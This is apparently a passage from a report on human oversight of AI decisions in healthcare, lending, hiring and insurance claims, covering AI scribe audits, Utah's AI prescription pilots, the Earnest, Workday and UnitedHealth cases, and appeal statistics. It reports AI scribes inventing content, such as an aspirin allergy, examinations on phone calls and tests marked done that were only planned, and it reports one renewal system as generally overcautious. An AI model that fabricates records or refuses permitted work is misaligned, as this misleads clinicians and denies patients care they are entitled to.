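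Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking each one against the note worked better. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes. If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would flag about 37 of them and 23 of the others, leaving 113 notes with omissions for a person to find. Another version caught 36.9%, including 59% of the omissions graded critical, but wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes. These rates come from a benchmark, and neither version's settings carried over to notes from real scribe products, so a clinic would have to recalibrate them. Both versions also missed omissions when the same fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

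### What studies of AI scribes have found

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes in the summer of 2026. They used 57 recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, 45 US outpatient visits and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. The scribes produced 565 notes. An AI model searched every note for errors in 12 passes, then two models from different companies tried to refute each important finding, and a third settled disagreements. Of 5,898 findings, 618 survived this check, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them.

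None of the scribes had access to a patient record, and that access might have prevented some errors. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates from the error count lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

The largest group of errors involved allergies and medicines. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. Two of the three products included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls, and all three recorded some planned tests as already done.

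In a US Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them, according to UW Medicine. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a back pain visit with background noise, where clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI averaged 20.3, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. NEJM Clinician reports that other recordings included accented speech or masks. The comparison may overstate how well clinicians usually do, because they also worked from recordings rather than from memory at the end of a full day.

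Ontario tested scribes before letting vendors sell them through a provincial purchasing scheme. Each vendor received the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals read the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports these results for the 20 approved vendors:

- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
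- 9 invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses found".
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Ontario approved all 20 vendors anyway. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, while having a presence in Ontario counted for 30%, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still pass. The evaluators also didn't watch the vendors produce their notes, so vendors could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports a caution that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025.

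The most encouraging figures come from a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, described by Fox and colleagues, in which physicians evaluated 356 notes that AI had drafted from their own visits. The most common problem was accidental omission, which they found in 18% of notes. A doctor who has forgotten a detail won't notice that it is missing, so the true share was probably higher.

### Why the error rates differ so much

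Some of these figures count notes and others count products. The Ontario figure of 60% is the share of products (12 vendors) that recorded the wrong drug. The share of notes with that error could be lower, because a scribe that makes a certain error in a quarter of its notes has a 44% chance of making it at least once in two tests (1 − 0.75²).

The standard for what counts as an error matters even more. Fox and colleagues took 115 of their notes and judged the same 1,295 possible errors in several ways:

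| Reviewer | Instruction | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model | Reject the finding if the note is at all defensible | 27.8% |
| Both models, with a third settling disagreements | The same | 27.8% |
| More lenient model | The same | 54.8% |
| Stricter model | Keep the finding if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected | 96.5% |

The scribes and notes were the same each time, so a vendor advertising the first figure and a critic quoting the last would both be telling the truth.

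Fox and colleagues don't regard any of these as the true rate, though some evidence suggests the strict count is too low. Two clinicians separately reviewed 13 findings that the AI panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real failures. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in those reviews, so they may have been inclined to agree with anything someone had flagged.

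Different standards also change which errors look most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier studies with human reviewers, but only 23% in the audit by Fox and colleagues. Their panel rejected most omissions because it is easy to argue that a missing fact didn't matter or appears elsewhere in the note. The share of notes with an omission was 15.4% in their audit, close to the 18% in Taylor's pilot.

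Physicians' notes contain errors too. In one AI scribe vendor's evaluation, raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. A clinic that wants to know whether an AI scribe has made its records worse therefore needs to check some physicians' notes by the same rules it uses for the AI notes.

In England, health service guidance requires organisations to obtain the supplier's error rate before they adopt an AI scribe. A buyer should also ask how the supplier counts errors, then count them the same way in notes from its own clinics.

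### When a doctor's review improves a diagnosis

In several studies, language models working alone have matched or outscored doctors on written cases. But a written case contains the findings that someone thought worth recording. A model that diagnoses from a real record will lack any findings the scribe left out.

Doctors don't reliably catch the AI's mistakes, as the mammography experiment and the trial of 44 physicians with AI training showed. Expertise in the exact problem seems to help. In a cardiology trial, 6.5% of the AI's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, and the specialists overseeing it caught most of them. A clinic that uses such a tool because it has no specialist can't count on that check.

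A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Reviewing every case reduces the number of errors only if

a × d > (1 − a) × f

where a is the share of AI answers that are wrong, d is the share of those that the doctor corrects, and f is the share of right answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones.

Suppose a doctor corrects 60% of an AI's wrong diagnoses but wrongly changes 3% of its correct ones. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, she removes 60 errors and adds 27, which leaves 67. If a better AI is wrong in only 20 cases, she removes 12 errors and adds about 29, so her review raises the total from 20 to about 37.

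That isn't yet a reason to drop the review, because the errors may differ in seriousness. If the 12 include missed heart attacks and the 29 lead to unnecessary blood tests, the review is worth having. A hospital should record both kinds of change and what happened to the patients. A full review makes sense where an error could do serious harm, or where the doctor has evidence that the model lacks, such as an examination of the patient. Elsewhere, checking a sample may be enough once the hospital has tested the system on its own patients. When a doctor wants to overrule a well-tested system without new evidence, a second doctor can decide.

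### How the FDA treats software that a clinician can check

Under US law, software that helps clinicians decide is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains them in guidance dated January 29, 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a version from earlier that month:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
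2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Small differences in what a tool does can change how the FDA regulates it. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms and earlier treatment, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. If the tool also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection, it remains a regulated device. A tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is also a regulated device, although one that predicts future risk more generally may not be.

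That difference exists because a clinician in a hurry may have no time to check. National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider both time pressure and the level of automation when it judges the fourth condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical" and that the guidance doesn't address tools for patients.

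The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible. A tool that shows its sources allows an independent check, but the condition doesn't require doctors to open those sources or hospitals to allow time for it. The hospital still has to make sure that somebody does the check. Britain also relies on doctors to check. Fox and colleagues explain that a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device there, and that this status depends on the review. Their audit didn't measure how many errors a clinician would catch before signing.

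The FDA has not settled how to regulate generative AI. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper that considers judging devices by their clinical significance and autonomy. The paper is not even draft policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Comments closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500, which gave very different advice. In July, a spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbots.

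### Utah's prescription pilots

In January 2026, Utah started a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary in JAMA Health Forum (2026). State and federal law don't technically allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

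In Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refill system, doctors were to review the output for the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when that review was still under way. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

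*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides Utah prepared for its medical licensing board, also reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. It describes the system as generally overcautious and most of the disagreements as low-risk. On that evidence, the AI roughly matches doctors at a narrow task. But agreement is a weak measure of safety if reviewers see the AI's recommendation first.

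Other Utah agreements allow less oversight only after physicians have agreed with the AI often enough. Legion, a company that also renews prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement in 250 cases that a physician reviews before release, then more than 99% in 1,000 cases that physicians review afterwards. After that, the Utah Department of Commerce requires only monthly random samples. Doctronic's 91% would have met neither threshold. If two doctors judging separately agree in only about nine cases out of ten, a reviewer who agrees with an AI 98% of the time may have easier cases or may not be checking properly. The state would learn more if reviewers made their own decisions before seeing the AI's answer.

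The first stage is also too short to rule out rare, dangerous errors. If the system made such an error in 0.5% of cases, there would be a 29% chance of seeing none in 250 cases (0.995²⁵⁰).

Utah's medical licensing board warned that the AI would authorise renewals without adequate oversight. State officials declined to suspend the pilot, and on October 5, 2026, they announced three more (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). One plans pelvic floor exercises. In another, August AI will renew prescriptions but can't start a drug or change a dose. In the third, Nolla Health's app can issue first-time prescriptions for topical acne treatments.

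In the first phase, two physicians will review each of Nolla's prescriptions before it goes to a pharmacist. In the second, they will review every prescription after it has gone to the pharmacist, and in the last, they need to review only a sample of at least 10%. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement and must catch every patient who should not have the drug. The second requirement is the better safety test, but passing it proves little if few such patients apply. Evaluators could add invented patients with a known reason for refusal.

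From the second phase on, the physicians' review comes too late to be an independent check. A pharmacist can still refuse to dispense, but may not see the information the app used. Missing records are a problem for renewals too, because a system could renew a dose that a recent kidney test had shown to be unsafe. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should be required to have access to patients' health records, and the state's slides list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

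Utah has agreed only to forgo certain state enforcement, according to Holland & Knight. The agreements don't protect companies or clinicians from liability in lawsuits, or change the professional standard of care.

### Signing notes while memory is fresh

The doctor who saw the patient is the best available check on an ordinary note, because she remembers the visit clearly for a few minutes afterwards. By evening, after 20 patients, she will have forgotten much of it. Clinics should leave time to review and sign each note before the next patient, or at least before the end of the session. At two minutes each, 20 notes take 40 minutes a day, and a manager who fills that time with extra appointments removes the check. TechTarget reports the same worry, that expected time savings may bring more work and leave less protected time for review.

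Before opening the draft, the doctor can write down the diagnosis, any allergies and every change in medication. This takes perhaps 20 seconds, and comparing the draft with her list makes omissions much easier to see. The software should not let the draft feed into referral letters, orders or other AI summaries until she signs it.

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that scribe software make users confirm that they have reviewed the note. A single click would be little proof of review, so making the doctor confirm each allergy and dose separately would be more useful.

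### Mechanical checks of medicines and allergies

Many of the errors in the audit conflict with something the clinic's computers already hold. Before the doctor signs, a script can compare:

- medicines and doses with the prescriptions the doctor entered and with pharmacy records;
- allergies with the existing list;
- a physical examination with the type of appointment, since a telephone call can't include one;
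- a test recorded as done with the results system;
- the patient's name and sex with the registration details.

The script should block the note until someone resolves each conflict, and it shouldn't treat an empty allergy field as "none". If the doctor must choose between "none known", "not asked" and a named allergy, the omission in the earlier example would be visible. The paracetamol error would still get through if the doctor had mentioned the dose without prescribing it, because the script would have nothing to compare it with.

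### Keeping some recordings for audit

A clinic can't measure what its notes omit by reading the notes alone, so it needs to keep some recordings. With patients' consent, it can keep a random sample for a fixed period and give only the auditors access. Recording tools can expose patient information. The Auditor General of Ontario describes a 2024 case in which an unapproved transcription tool recorded a hospital meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

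Auditors should list the important facts from the recording before they read the note. AI can help with the first pass. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models for all 565 notes, or roughly 94 cents each, but their method sends complete transcripts to two AI companies, which requires data agreements. An audit of 115 notes put the share of notes with an error between 20.5% and 36.6%. That range is narrow enough to show that a scribe has a problem, but too wide to choose between two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

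### A second reader for high-risk findings

Some conclusions need a second clinician's opinion however well the AI has performed, including a new cancer diagnosis, a chemotherapy dose, or a scan marked clear in a patient with alarming symptoms. The second clinician should look at the scan or test result itself and record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer.

Hospitals can choose these cases by diagnosis, drug or symptom, but not by the AI's own urgency rating, which would probably be low for a cancer it had missed.

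### Limits on autonomous orders

Where AI issues orders itself, the hospital should enforce the limits in separate software that the AI can't change. That software can hold a list of permitted drugs, reject any new drug or changed dose, and stop every order that conflicts with an allergy or a recent test result. A daily cap limits the harm from repeated faults. If an update made the system approve every request, a cap of 50 and a review each evening would keep the damage to 50 prescriptions.

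Renewal length also matters when doctors review renewals afterwards. If they check a monthly sample, a patient with a wrong 90-day renewal may take the drug for a month before anyone looks, and most wrong renewals will never be sampled. Having a doctor check each patient's first renewal before release would catch some errors before they reach the patient, and starting with 30-day renewals would shorten the effect of the rest.

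## Lending, hiring and insurance claims

Lenders, employers and health insurers often use AI scores or recommendations to accept or refuse thousands of people their staff never speak to, whereas a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note has at least met the patient. People who are refused seldom learn exactly why, so they can't point out that the software misread a payslip or overlooked a qualification.

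One fault can also affect a group of people in the same way. Suppose a bank's software reads self-employed applicants' income as zero whenever they upload a certain tax form. If 2% of 50,000 applicants use that form, the bank scores 1,000 people wrongly. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, which could well seem correct. Only the bank could see the pattern, and the lost business won't appear as a loss in its accounts.

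### Why outcome data hide wrongful refusals

A lender learns whether its approvals were sound by seeing who repays. If it approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants and 4% of those borrowers default, it can count 240 bad loans. It can't count how many of the 4,000 applicants it rejected would have repaid, because they never got loans. An employer likewise notices a bad hire within months, but not the good work a rejected applicant does for a competitor.

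The usual performance figures can therefore look normal while wrongful refusals rise. When the tax form fault starts, the default rate among approved borrowers stays at about 4%, but the bank makes fewer loans. If 600 of the 1,000 people met its criteria and each loan would have earned $1,500, the fault costs the bank $900,000. Retraining the model on last year's loans won't fix the fault, because the data doesn't include the applicants who were wrongly refused.

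A lender can fill some of this gap by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. Suppose it makes 100 such loans, earning $1,500 on each one that is repaid and losing $8,000 on each default. If 20 borrowers default, the lender loses $40,000 overall, so refusing this group was sensible on average even though 80 of the 100 repaid. "Would have repaid" is therefore a poor definition of a wrongful refusal. A better test is whether the applicant's true facts met the lender's own lawful criteria, which a reviewer can settle by reopening the file. This approach suits insurance claims best, because the policy and the medical record usually contain the answer.

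### Lending: reasons that don't match the refusal

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that turns down an application to give the applicant specific reasons. If the reasons are true, this is a modest check, because an applicant told that her income was too low can compare the lender's figure with her payslip.

Earnest Operations, a student loan company that scores applications with AI models, agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing, and no court ruled on them. The details below are the attorney general's account in the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

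Earnest employees who declined an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models used, so employees picked a different reason. Earnest later had a model generate the reasons. When that model failed to give a specific reason, an employee had to infer why the scoring model had declined the application. An applicant who was told "insufficient income" when the real reason was her college could get a raise, apply again and be declined again.

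Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. A model can produce such a gap, known as disparate impact, without any data on race. Until June 2023, Earnest also had a rule that automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, before assessing whether they could repay.

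According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact. It also designed a later model partly to replicate decisions from an earlier one, which relied on people's discretionary choices about what to count. Earnest's written policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion was fair, but the officer never received a certificate, so an audit of the policy alone would have missed the failure.

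The settlement requires yearly tests, and extra tests after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest must record the inputs and prediction for each application and how it used the prediction. It must also keep the repayment history for approved loans.

President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement, but states and private plaintiffs can still bring cases.

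### Hiring: who rejects the applicant

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's recruiting software. One rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, which made him suspect that no person had read his application, according to Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

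In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the rest of the case continue, including the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent. On June 22, 2026, she largely rejected Workday's latest attempt to get the suit dismissed, as Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law can proceed, but a claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds.

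Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that the June order is not a final ruling on the merits. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The order matters to employers outside California because the plaintiffs say that Workday's scoring and rejection decisions originate in the state, and Lin accepted this as enough, at this stage, for California law to apply.

Workday told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its tools don't make hiring decisions, customers keep full control, and the software considers only job qualifications. The plaintiffs argue that the software relies on proxies such as gaps in employment, which can count against people who have been ill. A tool could ignore disability, as Workday says, and still favour people with unbroken careers.

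An employer can check its settings to see how much control it has. If every application below a certain score automatically gets a rejection email, the score determines the decision. The time of the email is weak evidence of whether a person decided, since a recruiter's decisions may go out in an overnight batch.

Having a recruiter make the final choice may not remove the bias either. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people who chose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how strongly it favoured one group.

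University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates without AI or with neutral AI, but tended to follow the AI when it was biased. The 90% figure in the headline of TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* is the top of the range, not an average. Wilson told HR Dive that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases".

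The participants weren't filling real vacancies, so the 90% figure doesn't estimate what a company's recruiters would do, and the experiment didn't measure how biased real tools are. But it does show a problem that careful reading can't solve. Because the candidates were equally qualified, a reviewer who read every résumé would have found no wrong choices to correct. The bias appears only when someone counts the choices by group. An employer that tested its recruiters without the AI would also have missed the problem, because they would have chosen fairly.

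Short résumés may need extra attention. TechRepublic describes an earlier test of language models in which biased outcomes rose by 22.2% when the résumés contained only a name and a job title. Career changers, new entrants and people returning to work often have the least to put on a résumé.

### Insurance claims: predictions and bulk denials

The best-known claims case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the lawsuit that families filed in November 2023. After Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle, UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His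 family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The families allege that UnitedHealth knew patients won about 90% of appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said that the suit has no merit and that it uses the tool only to help staff, families and providers plan care, not to make coverage decisions.

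A target like that would be a mistake even with an accurate model. If the model predicts the median stay of similar patients, half of them will need longer, so an insurer that treats the prediction as a limit will cut off many people with normal needs.

In February 2025, Judge Tunheim allowed the families' breach-of-contract claims to continue. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information on how it built nH Predict and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors. By October 2026, the court had not certified a class or decided whether the tool determined coverage. The insurer Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

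Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that Cigna's doctors rejected claims that software had marked for denial, without opening the files. Their report drew on internal documents and former executives. "We literally click and submit," said one former company doctor. According to the later lawsuit, the doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second.

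Cigna has said that the system, PxDx, is simple software that matches billing codes rather than AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine treatment that patients have already had. That may well be a fair description of the technology, but if the doctors worked as the plaintiffs say, their signatures were not an independent check, whether or not AI produced the list. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California on October 30, 2026, to approve a class of 3 million members.

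### Appeals as a check

Companies often cite appeals as the safeguard against wrong refusals. An appeal brings new evidence and a fresh review, but only for people who ask for one, and only after the refusal has taken effect.

The most detailed figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that the US government funds mainly for older people. The health department's inspector general examined 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). In June 2024, the insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports the results of appeals against those denials. A companion report, *The Three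 Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive kinds of care.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, adds appeal rates for the two expensive kinds in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). It gives totals for all care in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and figures for individual plans sold on HealthCare.gov in KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Multiplying the appeal rate by the reversal rate gives the last column:

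| Refusals | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Reversed, as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| HealthCare.gov in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

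The reversal rate for nursing facilities is more than twice the rate for the other two kinds of care, but the shares in the last column are much closer because fewer people appealed nursing facility denials. On HealthCare.gov plans, where many denials are for administrative reasons, appeals reversed about one in 1,000 denied claims. Even if every appeal had succeeded, only three in 1,000 would have been reversed.

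Of 1,000 nursing facility refusals, patients appeal 180 and win 171, or 95%. That rate can't be applied to all 1,000, because nobody has reviewed the other 820. Based on the appeals alone, the share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 17%, if those 820 were all correct, to 99%, if they were all wrong.

Reviewing a random sample of the refusals that were not appealed gives an estimate of how many were wrong. Suppose an independent doctor reviews 100 of these 820 refusals and finds that 20 should have been approvals. That suggests about 164 errors among the 820. Adding the 171 corrected on appeal gives a total of 335, or roughly a third of all refusals. Allowing for chance in the sample, the share is probably between 28% and 41%. If the total is 335, appeals would have corrected about half of the errors.

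Even the 171 may not all be errors by the insurer. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. KFF also suggests that Medicare Advantage insurers may concede to protect a plan's quality rating, because a denial they uphold goes to an outside reviewer and losing there hurts the rating. Conceding may be easier when few patients appeal.

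Figures for 2025 fit that explanation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, but 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans, where cases don't automatically go to an outside reviewer. A low reversal rate can mean that the original decisions were sound or that the appeals department is reluctant to reverse them.

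naviHealth denied 14% of the nursing facility requests it handled, against 11% for insurers that processed their own, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. Those figures cover every denial, however naviHealth reached it, so they don't measure nH Predict's accuracy. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, told Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that the inspector general ignored missing paperwork and well-documented problems with the cost and quality of such care. But missing paperwork can't excuse the delay entirely. A system that detects a missing document could ask for it before refusing.

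### What the law requires of the human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

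*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes a prediction from a recommendation, a decision and its execution. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar distinction when it argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by placing an employee between the score and the refusal. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so companies should check the current text.

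The EU's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not mention private insurers' decisions on claims, so a claims tool may fall outside these duties but still come under Article 22 of the GDPR.

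National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses on that list, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

US rules depend on the state and the decision. These are some of the main ones:

| Rule | Decision | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | Yearly independent bias audit; notice to candidates |
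| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from January 1, 2026 | Employment | No AI use with a discriminatory effect; notice to workers and applicants |
| California civil rights rules, from October 1, 2025 | Employment | Discrimination law covers automated systems; employers keep records for four years |
| California privacy rules, compliance by January 1, 2027 | Lending, hiring, healthcare and others | Notice, access to an explanation and, with exceptions, an opt-out when software replaces human decisions |
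| California SB 1120, from January 1, 2025 | Medical necessity | A licensed professional decides, using the patient's own circumstances |
| Texas SB 815 (2025) | Medical necessity | No automated system may make an adverse decision, even in part |
| Arizona HB 2175, from July 1, 2026 | Medical necessity | A medical director reviews each denial individually |

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and then postponed it, so employers there should check its current version and effective date. State insurance rules mostly don't apply to Medicare Advantage or to plans that large employers fund themselves. Federal rules require a physician or other suitable professional to review any Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity.

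### Making human review more than a formality

Under California's privacy rules, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who approves a batch without opening a file would fail the second requirement. A recruiter who reads each résumé could meet all three and still follow a biased ranking.

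Employees' power to overrule software depends on their incentives as well as their job titles. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that care coordinators risked discipline for letting patients stay longer than the software predicted. If that is true, the coordinators had little practical power to overrule it, even if they were formally allowed to. Managers should never set targets for how often staff agree with the software.

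Letting reviewers override a model without rules can lead to inconsistent decisions. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says that until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model with no written policy on exceptions and no consistent record of why. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results, and an underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Reviewers therefore need written criteria and should record a reason for each decision, writing as much when they confirm the tool's answer as when they reverse it.

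A company can check its logs to see whether reviewers have time to use their authority. One person who signs off 400 claims a day can't be reading the medical records properly. The company should also look into reviewers who never disagree with the tool. If 1% of the tool's refusals were wrong, a careful team that reviewed 2,000 of them would almost certainly reverse at least one.

### Random review of refusals and approvals

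The main control is to send a random sample of both refusals and approvals to a reviewer who can't see the score or the tool's decision. If the sample contains only refusals, the reviewer knows the tool's decision before opening the file. The reviewer should work from the original payslips, résumés or medical records, not from extracted data.

Suppose the lender with 4,000 refusals and 6,000 approvals has 100 of each reviewed, and the reviewer would reverse eight refusals and two approvals. That suggests about 320 wrongful refusals and 120 wrongful approvals. Because the sample is small, the true number of wrongful refusals could plausibly be from 160 to 600, but previously the lender had no estimate. In hiring, a second reviewer should look at each disputed file, because reasonable people disagree about candidates.

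The review works best before the refusals go out. US lenders generally have 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, so they can usually hold refusals overnight and still meet the deadline. Medicare Advantage insurers had up to 14 days to answer standard requests in 2025, and the median response took about one day, according to KFF. Urgent medical requests can't wait, so a clinician should review those refusals immediately.

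### Comparing outcomes across groups

To detect a biased ranking like the one in the hiring experiment, employers need to compare pass rates between groups. Suppose a tool passes 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group (30%) and 42 of 200 from another (21%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.7, and US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 (four-fifths) as a warning sign. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about 1 in 100 tests.

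The groups may differ in a qualification that the job requires, so the gap doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. The next step is to remove one input at a time, rerun the scores and see whether the gap shrinks without the predictions getting much worse. Testing the college default rate this way could have alerted Earnest to the effect that the attorney general alleges. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, so they have to estimate it from names and addresses, which makes small gaps hard to detect.

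### Tracing each reason to the file

Every reason in a refusal letter should link to a value in the application and to the document that value came from. The company can test the reason by changing the value in a copy of the application and scoring it again. If the letter cites low income but a higher income doesn't change the score, the stated reason is wrong. The menu of reasons should include "reason not found", and when that option is chosen, the company should hold the letter until someone can explain the refusal.

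### Suspending refusals when reversals rise

A company should decide in advance how many reversals will make it stop relying on the tool. Suppose reviewers normally reverse 5% of a weekly random sample of 100 refusals, and the company sets the limit at 12. Chance alone would produce 12 or more reversals about once in four or five years. If a fault raised the rate of wrongful refusals to 20%, the first full weekly sample would have about a 99% chance of reaching the limit. Appeals would reveal the fault much later, because people need time to file them and most never do.

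Once the limit is reached, refusals should be held for a person to review, while approvals can continue if the sample of approvals is clean. The company then has to find everyone the fault affected. In the tax form example, that means finding every application that contained the form, including those from before the alarm, and scoring all 1,000 again.

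## Accounting, payments and investment decisions

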